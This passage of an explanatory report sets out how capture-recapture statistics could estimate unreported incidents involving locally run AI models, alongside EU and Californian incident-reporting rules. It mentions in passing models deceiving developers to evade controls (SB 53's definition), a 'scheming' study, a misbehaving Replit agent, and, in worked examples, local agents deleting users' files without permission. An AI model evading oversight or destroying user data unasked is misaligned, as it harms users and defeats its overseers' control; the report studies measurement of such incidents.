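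| EU AI Act, Article 55, as applied by Commitment 9 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | As above, with 5 days for cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in 24-hour cases |

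SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident: death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same term and definition. An earlier version tied its definition of a safety incident to a critical-harm threshold of either 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

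Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment delayed them. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

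It is less clear whether Article 73 was delayed too. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which suggests it has applied since August 2, 2026, as originally planned. Even so, regulators can expect few Article 73 reports before December 2027, because most of the rules for the systems it covers are not yet in force.

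The Digital Omnibus amendment did not change when Article 55 applies. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, confirms that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

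Researchers generally cannot see the resulting reports. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities but not to the public. Under the European Commission's code, the Act's confidentiality rules apply to information sent to the AI Office. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, although the state must publish anonymized annual summaries from 2027. Summary totals cannot be matched with individual entries on another list. To use the reports for capture-recapture, an analyst would need the regulator to match them or entrust the matching to an intermediary.

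### What a provider without telemetry can report

Under Commitment 9, the reporting deadline runs from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose a local model causes 1,000 serious incidents in a year and its developer learns of 30. The developer can comply fully by reporting those 30 on time, but the regulator would still receive reports of only 3% of the incidents.

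The code requires providers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and downstream companies about any direct reporting channels. These are the main ways the developer of a downloaded model can learn of an incident, so the regulator's file will repeat much of what the press and public databases already contain. Only direct reports from users and downstream companies would add independent information.

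The reports would also lack detail. Providers are supposed to describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including the inputs to the model, but only to the best of their knowledge. Under the code, they should track relevant information in advance, because it may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time they learn of an incident. The developer of a local model cannot do that, because any logs are on the user's machine. The dates, places and model versions needed for record linkage may be missing. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* adds that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, so two providers could treat the same event differently.

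Article 73 could produce better information because it applies to the provider of a complete system, and that provider may have a contract with its customers. A company that sells hospitals a locally installed tool can ask them to report failures. Article 26 of the Act also requires organizations that use a high-risk system to tell the provider about serious incidents, but that duty is in Chapter III, where most of the high-risk obligations have been postponed. If a European clinic built its own tool from a downloaded model, the clinic might count as the provider. It would then have to report its own mistakes, but only if the tool qualified as high-risk.

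California's definition fits open-weight models poorly. Unauthorized access to weights means little when anyone may download them. The deception clause covers models that evade their developer's controls or monitoring, and a local copy has no such monitoring to evade. The other two categories could apply, but a missed allergy would not fall under either. New York's law has the same limits because it uses the same definition.

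### False headlines on the iPhone

Errors in Apple's notification summaries are a well-documented example of on-device failure. Apple introduced the feature, which condenses a stack of notifications into a short text, in late 2024. According to the company's 2024 technical paper on its language models, the on-device model produces these summaries. In December 2024, the BBC reported that a summary of its news alerts had falsely said that the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. The BBC complained to Apple. A ProPublica journalist posted another example on the social network Bluesky, a summary of New York Times alerts that said Israel's prime minister had been arrested, when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

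Databases built from news reports are likely to include a case like this, because journalists around the world covered it. An entry based on their articles would probably name "Apple Intelligence", Apple's brand for its AI features. The brand covers both models that run on the device and larger ones that run on Apple's servers, so an analyst would need the technical paper to classify the incident as local.

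The other sources would probably contain little or nothing about this case. *Scheming in the wild* collected later posts, from X rather than Bluesky, and its scoring would have treated a garbled headline as an ordinary error. Apple's operating system has no public issue tracker, so bug reports go to the company. None of the EU or state reporting duties applied in December 2024. They probably would not cover the case today either, since a false headline is not in itself one of the listed harms and a model small enough for a phone is unlikely to count as one of the most advanced models.

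The errors became public because they appeared under the names of news organizations, which had a reason to object and an audience to tell. The same feature also summarized private messages. A person who received a misleading summary of a relative's text could open the original, see the mistake and not report it, leaving no outside record.

Nobody outside Apple knows how many phones displayed a false headline. Each phone generated its own summary from the notifications it had received, so two owners could see different errors about the same story. A database might record the episode as a single incident, but counting each misled reader separately could give thousands.

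### Which sources share reports

Two lists that draw on the same reports give too low an estimate of the total, and the three public databases are the clearest example. *Whose Risks Count?* merged their records by first joining entries that cited the same article. An analyst should combine the three databases into a single news list and look for a second list that draws on other sources.

Other connections are less direct. Users of X were the first to report that a Replit coding agent had misbehaved, and the case then attracted wide attention. Reports also move from news outlets to X. One incident in *Scheming in the wild* is a family's lawsuit over a murder-suicide, which Reuters had covered before it reached the study through X. A single event could therefore appear in a court file, a news database and a collection of posts.

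Aviation shows that a separate group of reporters can add both reports and details. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% of collisions were reported to the US aviation regulator. Air traffic staff, who have their own reporting channel and see different things from pilots and airport workers, supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources. For local AI models, the closest equivalent would be separate channels for the people who use a tool, those who install it and those it affects.

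Two sources that rarely share reports may still be a poor pair. Issue trackers and news databases have few entries in common partly because trackers collect software faults and news databases newsworthy harm. They would be useful together only for incidents that both could plausibly record, such as a local agent deleting someone's files. Neither is likely to help with the clinic's missed allergy, for which an analyst would need the incident files of hospitals, clinics or their insurers. The ratings in this table are judgments based on how each source gets its reports, since nobody appears to have measured the overlaps for local models.

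| Pair of sources | Likely to share reports? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Very likely | Both rely on the same press coverage, so they are close to one list |
| AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | Very likely | Both rely on press coverage and public submissions |
| News databases and court files | Likely | Journalists cover lawsuits, and the OECD plans to add court rulings |
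| News databases and providers' reports to regulators | Likely | Providers search the press and the databases for incidents |
| X posts and providers' reports to regulators | Possible | Providers who follow the EU code also review social media |
| News databases and X posts | Possible | Viral posts become news, and users repost news stories |
| X posts and issue trackers | Possible | Many software developers use both |
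| News databases and issue trackers | Unlikely | Few software faults become news |
| Issue trackers and consumer complaints | Unlikely | Different people report, usually about different problems |

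## Estimating the total from two sources

An analyst with two lists of the same kind of incident, covering the same place and months, can match their entries and use a few lines of arithmetic to estimate how many incidents both lists missed. Judging whether that estimate is too high or too low is harder. The best worked examples come from drug and vaccine safety.

### A table with one empty cell

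In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, Rey, Gras and colleagues (2022) estimated how many sudden kidney injuries drugs had caused among patients at a university hospital in Amiens, France, in the first half of 2019. They built their first list, a cohort of hospital patients, from discharge data and medical records. A pharmacologist read each record and scored how likely a drug was to have caused the injury, which produced 445 cases. The second list was the national database to which French health professionals must report drug reactions. It held 36 cases from the same hospital and months, 27 of which were also in the cohort.

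| | In the national database | Not in the national database | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the hospital cohort | 27 | 418 | 445 |
| Not in the hospital cohort | 9 | x | unknown |
| Total | 36 | unknown | N |

Doctors reported 27 of the 445 cases in the cohort (top row), or 6.1%. Suppose they also reported 6.1% of the cases that the cohort missed. The 9 cases in the bottom row would then be 6.1% of about 148 missed cases. Since 9 of those are in the database, about 139 are on neither list. Adding them to the 454 known cases gives a total of about 593.

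The same reasoning works for any two lists. Let m be the number of incidents on both lists, b the number on the first list only, c the number on the second list only, and x the number on neither. If being on the first list makes no difference to the chance of being on the second, the odds of being on the second list are the same in both rows:

**m / b = c / x, so x = b × c / m**

The four cells then add up to (m + b) × (m + c) / m, or n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists. Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

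The reporting fraction of the national database is 36/593, the same as 27/445, so an analyst can get it from the top row without estimating the total. The cohort does not have to be complete, but doctors must report its cases at the same rate as cases overall.

Chance also affects the overlap. The variance of the estimate, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is roughly n1 × n2 × b × c / m³, or 3,062 for the kidney data. The standard error is the square root of that, 55. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of 485 to 702, the same as Rey and colleagues published. The interval allows only for chance, so it would be just as narrow if doctors had reported the missed cases far less often than the others.

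### When few incidents match

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, because a chance shortfall in matches raises the estimate more than an equal excess lowers it. *Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women*, a Taiwanese study, found 16 miscarriages after influenza vaccination in a reporting system and 135 in a large linked database, with 6 matches. The simple formula gives 16 × 135 / 6 = 360. Three fewer matches would have raised that to 720, while three more would have lowered it only to 240.

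In 1951 the statistician D. G. Chapman proposed a correction that adds one to each count:

**N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1**

**variance = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) × (n1 − m) × (n2 − m) / [(m + 1)² × (m + 2)]**

For the Taiwanese data, this gives 17 × 136 / 7 − 1 = 329, the total the study published. For the kidney injuries, the correction only lowers the estimate from 593 to 588, because 27 matches are enough to keep the simple formula stable.

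*Hepatitis A surveillance*, which applied Chapman's formula to two sources of hepatitis cases, used a symmetrical interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side. That method would give 158 to 500 for the Taiwanese data, but the published interval is 196 to 553, which extends further above the estimate than below it. This shape suits small overlaps better, because the total could be far higher than the estimate but cannot be lower than the number of cases already known. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, also prefer an asymmetrical interval.

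If lists of 60 and 40 incidents have no matches, the simple formula divides by zero. Chapman's formula still gives an estimate of 2,500, with a symmetrical interval from about −900 to 5,900. One match would halve the estimate to about 1,250, and a second would reduce it to 833. An analyst with so few matches should publish the lists and their overlap but no total.

### Which kidney injuries doctors reported

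Rey and colleagues repeated the calculation for injuries that began before the patient came to the hospital (community-acquired) and those that began during the stay (hospital-acquired).

| Kidney injuries | Cohort | Database | Both | On neither | Estimated total (95% interval) | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community-acquired | 180 | 25 | 19 | 51 | 237 (188–286) | 10.5% |
| Hospital-acquired | 265 | 11 | 8 | 96 | 364 (235–494) | 3.0% |
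| All | 445 | 36 | 27 | 139 | 593 (485–702) | 6.1% |

The interval for hospital-acquired injuries starts at 235, below the 268 different cases already on the two lists. Symmetrical intervals can have this problem, and it occurs here because only eight cases appeared on both lists.

Doctors reported community-acquired injuries more than three times as often as hospital-acquired ones. Rey and colleagues suggest that doctors are more likely to report an injury when it is the main reason for the hospital stay. If the same is true of AI, people would be more likely to report a model's error when it causes a new emergency than when it slightly worsens an existing illness or dispute.

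More severe injuries were also much more likely to be reported. Of the 36 reported injuries, 53% were in the most severe of three grades, compared with 18% of the 418 unreported ones. Patients needed dialysis in 28% of the reported cases and 7% of the others. The database held 19 of the 93 known injuries in the most severe grade (20%) but only 9 of the 262 in the mildest (3%). The true share of mild injuries reported is probably even lower, since the 262 exclude any that neither list recorded.

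All of this happened under a legal duty to report.

### Bowel obstruction after rotavirus vaccine

Reporting can also be much more complete. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) examined intussusception, a form of bowel obstruction, in infants who had received a rotavirus vaccine. The researchers linked reports in the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which depends on people sending them in, to cases from a case-control study and a retrospective cohort study of the vaccine. They kept only cases from the 19 states and seven months, December 1998 to June 1999, that all three sources covered. They matched infants by birth date, sex, state, vaccination date and diagnosis date.

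They found 84 cases and 35 matches, and estimated that VAERS had received 47% of all cases. At that rate, each report represents about two cases, whereas each report of a kidney injury in Amiens represents about sixteen. The difference makes sense, because an infant with a bowel obstruction becomes acutely ill, and parents and doctors can easily remember a recent vaccination. Many of the kidney patients were elderly and took several drugs, any of which might have caused the injury, and most of the injuries were mild.

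The linked data also showed that the risk of obstruction was 22.7 times normal three to seven days after vaccination and 4.4 times normal in the following week. These figures were close to those of the two earlier studies, which is reassuring about the quality of the linked data. But the agreement is a weak test of the 47%, because the linked data include cases from those studies and a relative risk can be accurate even if the total is wrong.

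This design is useful for AI incidents because its second and third sources did not depend on anyone deciding to file a report. For the clinic whose model left out a penicillin allergy, an equivalent would be to review patient records for allergy errors, whether or not anyone had complained.

### Which way the errors push

Rey and colleagues list six conditions for a valid estimate. The table combines two of them (a closed population, and a shared period and area) and adds the usual effect of breaking each condition.

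| Condition | How it fails | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry is a real case under the same definition | One list contains false or unrelated cases | Too high |
| Both lists cover one closed population, period and area | The lists cover different months or places | Usually too high |
| The analyst finds all matches, and all are true | Missed matches, or false ones | Too high for missed matches, too low for false ones |
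| The lists are independent | One list feeds the other, or people report to one instead of the other | Too low if one feeds the other, too high if people choose between them |
| All cases are equally likely to reach a given list | Severe cases reach both lists more easily | Too low |

An analyst can reduce the errors in the first three rows, which concern the case definition and record linkage, by checking entries. The errors in the last two rows are harder to fix. Doerfler and colleagues call independence "often difficult to meet", and *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (You, van der Laan and colleagues, 2021) found that a wrong assumption about how the lists relate can change the estimate dramatically. With only two lists, the data cannot show whether the assumption is wrong, because any value in the empty cell is compatible with the other three.

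Positive dependence means that being on one list makes an incident more likely to be on the other. This inflates the overlap between the lists, so they look more complete than they are and the estimate of the total is too low. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who seeks medical care and is therefore more likely to seek social services. A journalist who finds an AI incident in a public database and writes about it creates the same kind of dependence between the database and news reports.

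Unequal reporting has the same effect even when nobody copies anything. Suppose a model causes 100 severe incidents and 900 minor ones, and two lists collect reports separately:

| Incidents | True number | List A | List B | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Minor | 900 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 900 |
| All together | 1,000 | 150 | 140 | 39 | 538 |

The formula gives the exact total for each group separately but misses almost half of the incidents when the analyst pools the groups. The pooled overlap consists mostly of severe incidents, so it makes both lists seem to include a larger share of all incidents than they do.

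The error disappears if either list records severe and minor incidents at the same rate. If list B had recorded 20% of severe incidents and 20% of minor ones, it would have held 200 entries, 30 of them shared with list A, and the pooled estimate would have been 150 × 200 / 30 = 1,000. Doerfler and colleagues use this property in a design where one list is a random sample drawn independently of the other, so the other list doesn't have to be representative.

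In the kidney study, doctors reported community-acquired injuries far more often, but the hospital cohort found about the same share of both kinds, 76% and 73%. So adding the separate estimates for each kind gives 601, close to the pooled estimate of 593. Analysts should try such splits whenever there are enough matches. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* used a related check by the statisticians Sekar and Deming to look for underestimates that arise when two sources are both better at finding the same kinds of case. These checks can only detect differences that the reports record.

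The estimate is too high when incidents on one list are less likely to appear on the other. Suppose half of 1,000 incidents happen in hospitals and half in small clinics. One list records 40% of the hospital incidents and 10% of the clinic ones, and the other does the reverse. Each list has 250 entries, 40 incidents are on both, and the estimate is 1,563. Sun and colleagues mention clinics that serve separate neighborhoods as a real example. A reporting form can have the same effect if people who have already complained to a regulator see no reason to fill it in.

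### Was the kidney estimate too low?

Rey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test independence with only two sources. They defend assuming it because the hospital department that supplied the discharge data does not usually report drug reactions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* is more skeptical of this kind of pairing. It argues that analysts should strongly suspect positive dependence, because the hospital doctors who supply the diagnoses in the discharge data are often the same people who notify the other source.

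The second argument is more convincing, though it concerns infections. A doctor who suspects a drug and notes this in the patient's record makes the case easier for a reviewer to identify, and is also more likely to report it. Severity may add to the effect. Severe injuries were clearly overrepresented in the database, and if hospitals also record them more carefully than mild ones, they were overrepresented in the cohort too.

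The estimate of 593 could also be too high, because the pharmacologist accepted any case with a causality score above zero, and scores from one to four mean only that a drug was a "possible" cause. If a fifth of the cohort's cases had some other cause and none of those were in the national database, the correct estimate would be 356 × 36 / 27 = 475. So 593 is probably a lower bound under the study's own definition of a drug-induced injury, but it may not be under a stricter one.

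### Putting a number on dependence

An analyst can calculate how much a given amount of dependence would matter. The odds ratio compares the odds of being on the second list for incidents that are on the first list, m / b, with the odds for incidents that are not, c / x:

**odds ratio = (m × x) / (b × c), so x = odds ratio × b × c / m**

A ratio of 1 means independence and returns the original estimate. Ratios above 1 mean positive dependence, and ratios below 1 mean that the lists avoid each other. The ratio multiplies the number of unseen cases directly, so the kidney data give:

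| Odds ratio | Unseen cases | Total | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 524 | 6.9% |
| 1 | 139 | 593 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 279 | 733 | 4.9% |
| 3 | 418 | 872 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 697 | 1,151 | 3.1% |

Converting a ratio back into reporting rates helps show whether it is plausible. A ratio of 3 means that doctors reported 6.1% of the injuries in the cohort but only about 2.1% of those it missed. That would be plausible if the missed injuries were mostly mild, because the database held at most 3% of the mildest ones.

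A ratio of 3 gives a total well outside the published interval of 485 to 702. Sun and colleagues propose that analysts choose a range of ratios they can defend and calculate an interval that accounts for both that range and chance. For the kidney injuries, the symmetrical interval at a ratio of 3 runs from about 550 to 1,190. An analyst who believes the ratio lies between 1 and 3 would therefore report an interval of 485 to 1,190, which is more than three times as wide as the published one.

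*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) applies this kind of analysis to lists of killings in Kosovo. It uses the inverse of the ratio in the table above, so values below 1 mean positive dependence. A value of 0.51, equivalent to about 2 in the table, raised one two-list estimate to the level that the paper obtained under a different assumption about dependence. Even with the stronger positive dependence it tested, the estimates stayed within a factor of ten of the one for independent lists. Such results can show that a conclusion holds across a wide range of ratios, but identifying the correct ratio requires knowledge of how incidents reach each list.

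### Two lists of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor are a poor pair for this estimate, though the obvious one, because they share so much press coverage. Suppose that for some kind of local failure, one has 50 entries, the other has 80, and 40 are on both. The estimated total is 100, and the lists together contain 90 incidents, so they appear to cover 90% of the total. But they actually cover most of the incidents that made the news. When lists share a source, a large overlap reflects that shared source and is little evidence that the lists are complete.

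A combined news list and the public issue trackers of local AI software are a better pair of sources for incidents that both could record, such as a locally run agent deleting a user's files without permission. Suppose the trackers have 120 such incidents in a year, the news list has 25, and 10 are on both. Together they would contain 135 different incidents, and Chapman's formula would give an estimated total of 285, with a symmetrical interval of 168 to 402.

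The estimate of 285 is too low if incidents on one list are more likely to appear on the other. Journalists look for stories in issue trackers, and users who read a story may add their own experience to the tracker. The loss of a company's entire archive is also more likely to reach both lists than the loss of one person's holiday photos. But different users may report incidents in different places, which reduces the overlap. Programmers who install open-source agents know how to file an issue, while users of packaged products may have no public tracker and may contact a journalist instead. If this second effect is stronger, 285 is too high. Restricting both lists to software with a public tracker would remove much of this effect and leave mainly the errors that make the estimate too low.

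Plausible ratios vary widely. In this example, a ratio of 0.5 gives a total of about 218, and a ratio of 5 gives 960. A ratio of 5 would mean that 8% of the incidents on the trackers made the news, compared with just under 2% of all other incidents.

There is reason to expect high ratios for local models in particular, because every list that depends on reports misses the same failures, those that nobody notices or attributes to a model. Developers rarely fill this gap, even for AI in general. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, the organizations that provide or deploy AI systems had themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

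Suppose local models cause 1,000 incidents, and people notice and correctly attribute 200 of them. A regulator's file records 30% of those 200, a public database records 20%, and neither influences the other. The lists then have 60 and 40 entries, with 12 on both, so the formula gives 60 × 40 / 12 = 200, which is the number of recognized incidents but only a fifth of the true total. Across all 1,000 incidents, the odds ratio between the two lists is about 8, because both include only recognized incidents.

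### When to call the result a lower bound

A two-list estimate is best treated as a lower bound when the analyst has good reason to think that the remaining errors make it too low. Errors of this kind arise when both lists draw on the same news coverage, when both favor severe incidents, or when nobody recognizes a failure. At least one of these usually applies to local AI models. The analyst must also reduce the errors that make the estimate too high by removing doubtful entries, restricting both lists to the same kinds of incident, and accepting borderline matches, since missed matches raise the total.

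Even then, the lower end of the interval is a safer bound than the estimate itself, because chance could have made the overlap unusually small. In the example of the deleted files, suppose that 20 of the 120 tracker entries are removed as doubtful and that a lenient matching rule finds 15 matches instead of 10. Chapman's estimate falls from 285 to 163, and its interval starts at 119. The cleaned lists already contain 110 different incidents, so this cautious bound is only nine higher than a plain count.

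If being on one list could plausibly make an incident either more or less likely to be on the other, the estimate is not a lower bound. The analyst can then publish totals for a range of odds ratios below and above 1. The only firm minimum is the number of distinct, verified incidents across the two lists.

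## Estimating the total from three or more sources

With two lists, an analyst has to assume how being on one list affects an incident's chance of being on the other. A third list reveals part of that relationship, because the analyst can check which of its incidents also appear on each of the first two. Estimating a total from three or more lists is called multiple systems estimation. It rests on a weaker assumption than independence, but nobody can test that assumption either, and the method needs many more shared incidents to give a stable estimate.

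### Seven counts and an empty cell

Take cases in which a locally run agent deleted a user's files without permission. Suppose that in one year a combined news list (list 1), public issue trackers (list 2) and insurers' claims files (list 3) hold 180 different cases between them:

| | On list 3 and list 2 | On list 3, not list 2 | On list 2, not list 3 | On neither list 2 nor list 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
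| On list 1 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 60 |
| Not on list 1 | 10 | 30 | 40 | x |

All four counts are known for cases on list 3. The odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 for these cases is (8 × 30) / (12 × 10) = 2, so a case in the news has twice the odds of being on a tracker as one that isn't. For cases that the insurers missed, the number on neither of the other lists, x, is unknown. If the odds ratio is 2 there as well, then (20 × x) / (60 × 40) = 2, which makes x 240 and the total 420.

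For any three lists, the same reasoning gives:

**x = (list 1 only × list 2 only × list 3 only × all three) / (1 and 2 only × 1 and 3 only × 2 and 3 only)**

Here the estimated number of incidents missing from all three lists is (60 × 40 × 30 × 8) / (20 × 12 × 10) = 240. Adding the 180 listed incidents gives a total of 420. An analyst with only lists 1 and 2 would have 100 and 78 entries, with 28 shared, and would estimate a total of about 279. Lists 1 and 3 give 300, and lists 2 and 3 give 260. If 420 is right, all three pairwise estimates are too low because each pair of lists is positively dependent.

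### What the log-linear model assumes

A log-linear model calculates every cell of the table by multiplication. In this example it starts from the 240 cases on no list and multiplies by 1/4 for being on list 1, 1/6 for list 2 and 1/8 for list 3. If the lists were independent, lists 1 and 2 would share 240 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 10 cases that are not on list 3. They share 20, so the model multiplies by another factor of 2 for that pair. This factor, called a pairwise interaction, equals the odds ratio between the two lists. The factors for the other pairs are 1.6 (lists 1 and 3) and 2 (lists 2 and 3). The number of cases on all three lists is therefore 240 × 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/8 × 2 × 1.6 × 2 = 8.

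Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which gives the model its name:

**log(expected count) = μ + α1 + α2 + α3 + β12 + β13 + β23 + γ**

Each term applies only to cases on the lists in its subscript. The first term, μ, is the logarithm of the unseen count, and γ is a three-way interaction that applies only to cases on all three lists. The model has eight terms, but the analyst has only seven counts. Chan, Silverman and Vincent (2019) note in *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* that adding lists does not remove this shortage, because t lists produce 2^t cells and one is always unobserved. The analyst must therefore fix one term in advance, and the convention is to set γ to zero.

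Setting γ to zero means assuming that the odds ratio between any two lists is the same whether or not a case is on the third. This assumption would be wrong if, say, insurers searched the trackers only after a case had made the news, because trackers and claims files would then be more closely related among cases in the news than among the rest. Binette and Steorts (2021) show in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that, with three lists and a large sample, the estimated number of unseen cases is the true number multiplied by e^γ. If the true value of e^γ is 2, the estimate of 240 is double the real figure of 120.

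### One set of counts, several totals

The estimate is unstable because the formula multiplies and divides by small numbers. If lists 2 and 3 had shared 5 cases that were not on list 1, instead of 10, the estimate of unseen cases would have doubled to 480. If no case were on all three lists, the estimate would be zero. If any two lists shared no cases that were missing from the third, the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

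Errors in record linkage have a similar effect. If the analyst fails to link an insurer's claim to one of the eight cases on all three lists, that case is counted as appearing only on lists 1 and 2, the claim is counted as a separate case only on list 3, and the estimated total falls from 420 to 388. If the analyst instead fails to link a tracker entry to a claim for a case that never made the news, the estimate rises from 420 to 463. With only two lists, a missed match always raises the estimate.

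The margin of error is correspondingly wide. The variance of the logarithm of x is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the cell counts, so the smallest cells contribute the most. For these counts, the 95% interval is about 66 to 877 for unseen cases and about 246 to 1,057 for the total. Lists 1 and 2 alone give a much narrower interval of 208 to 349, but only because that estimate assumes the two lists are independent.

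Analysts often narrow the interval by dropping interactions for which the data provide little evidence. That can change the estimate a good deal:

| Assumption | Unseen | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three lists are independent | 111 | 291 |
| Lists 1 and 2 are independent among cases on list 3 and among the rest | 120 | 300 |
| Lists 1 and 3 are independent among cases on list 2 and among the rest | 150 | 330 |
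| Every pair may interact | 240 | 420 |

An ordinary goodness-of-fit test would not reject any of these models. Even the full independence model fits the seven counts well, so an automatic procedure that adds interactions only when they are statistically significant would keep that model and its estimate of 291.

Statisticians disagree about which interaction terms to include. Stephen Fienberg, who introduced log-linear models for this purpose in 1972, advised using the fewest terms that describe the data adequately, because each extra term adds variance. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* recommends keeping every interaction that the data can inform, because wrongly dropping one can bias the estimate by any amount. The second approach is safer for AI incidents because their sources very likely influence one another. Its wide interval also fairly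 reflects the uncertainty of an estimate based on 180 cases.

### An assumption that no data can test

The counts can provide evidence against dropping a pairwise interaction, but not against setting the three-way interaction to zero. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* explains why by separating two kinds of information. The seven counts show how recorded cases divide among the combinations of lists. The size of the unseen group depends instead on the probability that a case reaches no list. The only figure that bears directly on that probability is the number of recorded cases, and 180 recorded cases could be 43% of a total of 420 or 10% of a total of 1,800.

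To choose between such totals, the analyst must supply a rule that connects the recorded cases to the unseen ones, called the identifying assumption. Two models with different rules can match the recorded counts equally well and give totals that differ by any amount, so a good fit is no evidence that the total is right. More reports of the same kind would not help, because they would only make the estimates of the seven proportions more precise.

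The paper illustrates the problem using 4,400 killings in Kosovo between March and June 1999, recorded on four lists, three based on separate interviews with refugees and one on exhumations. Assuming no four-way interaction gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with an interval of 5,304 to 28,579. But with four lists, this assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, which are hard to relate to anything the interviewers did. The paper's preferred assumption is that two of the interview lists, from the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch, are independent. Both organizations interviewed widely in much the same places, and neither turned away witnesses who had already spoken to someone else. This assumption gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths, with an interval of 8,074 to 11,308.

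It may not be exactly right. Human Rights Watch chose some regions because of reports of abuses there, which could have led both organizations to the same deaths. If being on one list multiplied the odds of being on the other by about 1.4, the estimate would be 12,942. Two studies that used different data had estimated 8,000 and 12,000 deaths, so the lower figures are more credible than 16,941.

The paper concludes that an analyst who cannot justify an identifying assumption should publish no estimate. The usual defense of assuming no three-way interaction, which Binette and Steorts quote from earlier work, is that this assumption is more likely to be roughly true than the assumption of no pairwise interaction. That is a reason to prefer three lists to two, but it does not show that the assumption holds for any particular three lists.

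Unequal reporting is one common reason the three-list formula gives a wrong total. In the earlier example of 100 severe and 900 minor incidents, two lists that favored severe incidents gave an estimate of 538. Suppose a third list records 40% of the severe incidents and 10% of the minor ones, independently of the other two. The three-list formula then gives about 1,285, which is above the true total of 1,000. Binette and Steorts prove that when some cases are more likely than others to appear on each list, an estimate from three or more lists can err in either direction. An analyst therefore can't call a three-list estimate a lower bound merely because severe incidents attract more reports.

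Collecting more lists may not solve this. Binette and Steorts also consider a population in which about three-quarters of cases are on no list and the chance of being recorded varies moderately from case to case. They calculate that the estimate from three lists is about half the true total, and that using six lists instead makes almost no difference.

### Other ways to fill the empty cell

Latent class models account for unequal reporting by assuming that cases fall into a few hidden groups, such as conspicuous and inconspicuous failures, and that the lists are independent within each group. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* proves that the counts are certain to determine the unseen number only when there are at least twice as many lists as groups. Three lists therefore support only one group, which is the same as assuming independence, and two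 groups require four lists. Analysts often allow ten or more groups with only a handful of lists, so their results depend partly on the prior assumptions built into the software.

If the reports state what makes some cases easier to find, an analyst can use that information. As with two lists, the simplest way is to estimate the total for each level of severity separately and add the results. With many characteristics, the groups become too small, so statisticians model the chance of being recorded instead. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) combines such a model with a less demanding identifying assumption. With four lists, news reports and trackers need to be independent only among cases of the same severity that neither of the other two lists recorded. An analyst can discuss this assumption with people who know how the reports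 arise, which is hardly possible with an assumption about a ratio of odds ratios.

A more cautious option is a formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1987 for the minimum number of unseen cases. For three lists, the minimum is f1² / (3 × f2), where f1 is the number of cases on exactly one list and f2 is the number on exactly two. In the example, f1 is 130 and f2 is 42, which gives a minimum of 134 unseen cases and 314 cases in total. The formula allows for some cases being easier to find than others, but it assumes that the lists work independently and record similar shares of all cases. If people who report to one list avoid the others, the true number can be smaller than the calculated minimum.

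The analyst can also set bounds on the dependence between lists instead of seeking a single estimate. Among cases on list 3, the odds ratio between lists 1 and 2 was 2. If people who know the sources believe the ratio is between 1 and 4 among cases not on list 3, the estimated number of unseen cases is between 120 and 480, and the total is between 300 and 660. These ranges do not allow for chance. The method works well with three lists, but *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* points out that with more than three, it is hard to say even whether the highest-order interaction should be above or below 1.

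### The dispute over modern slavery

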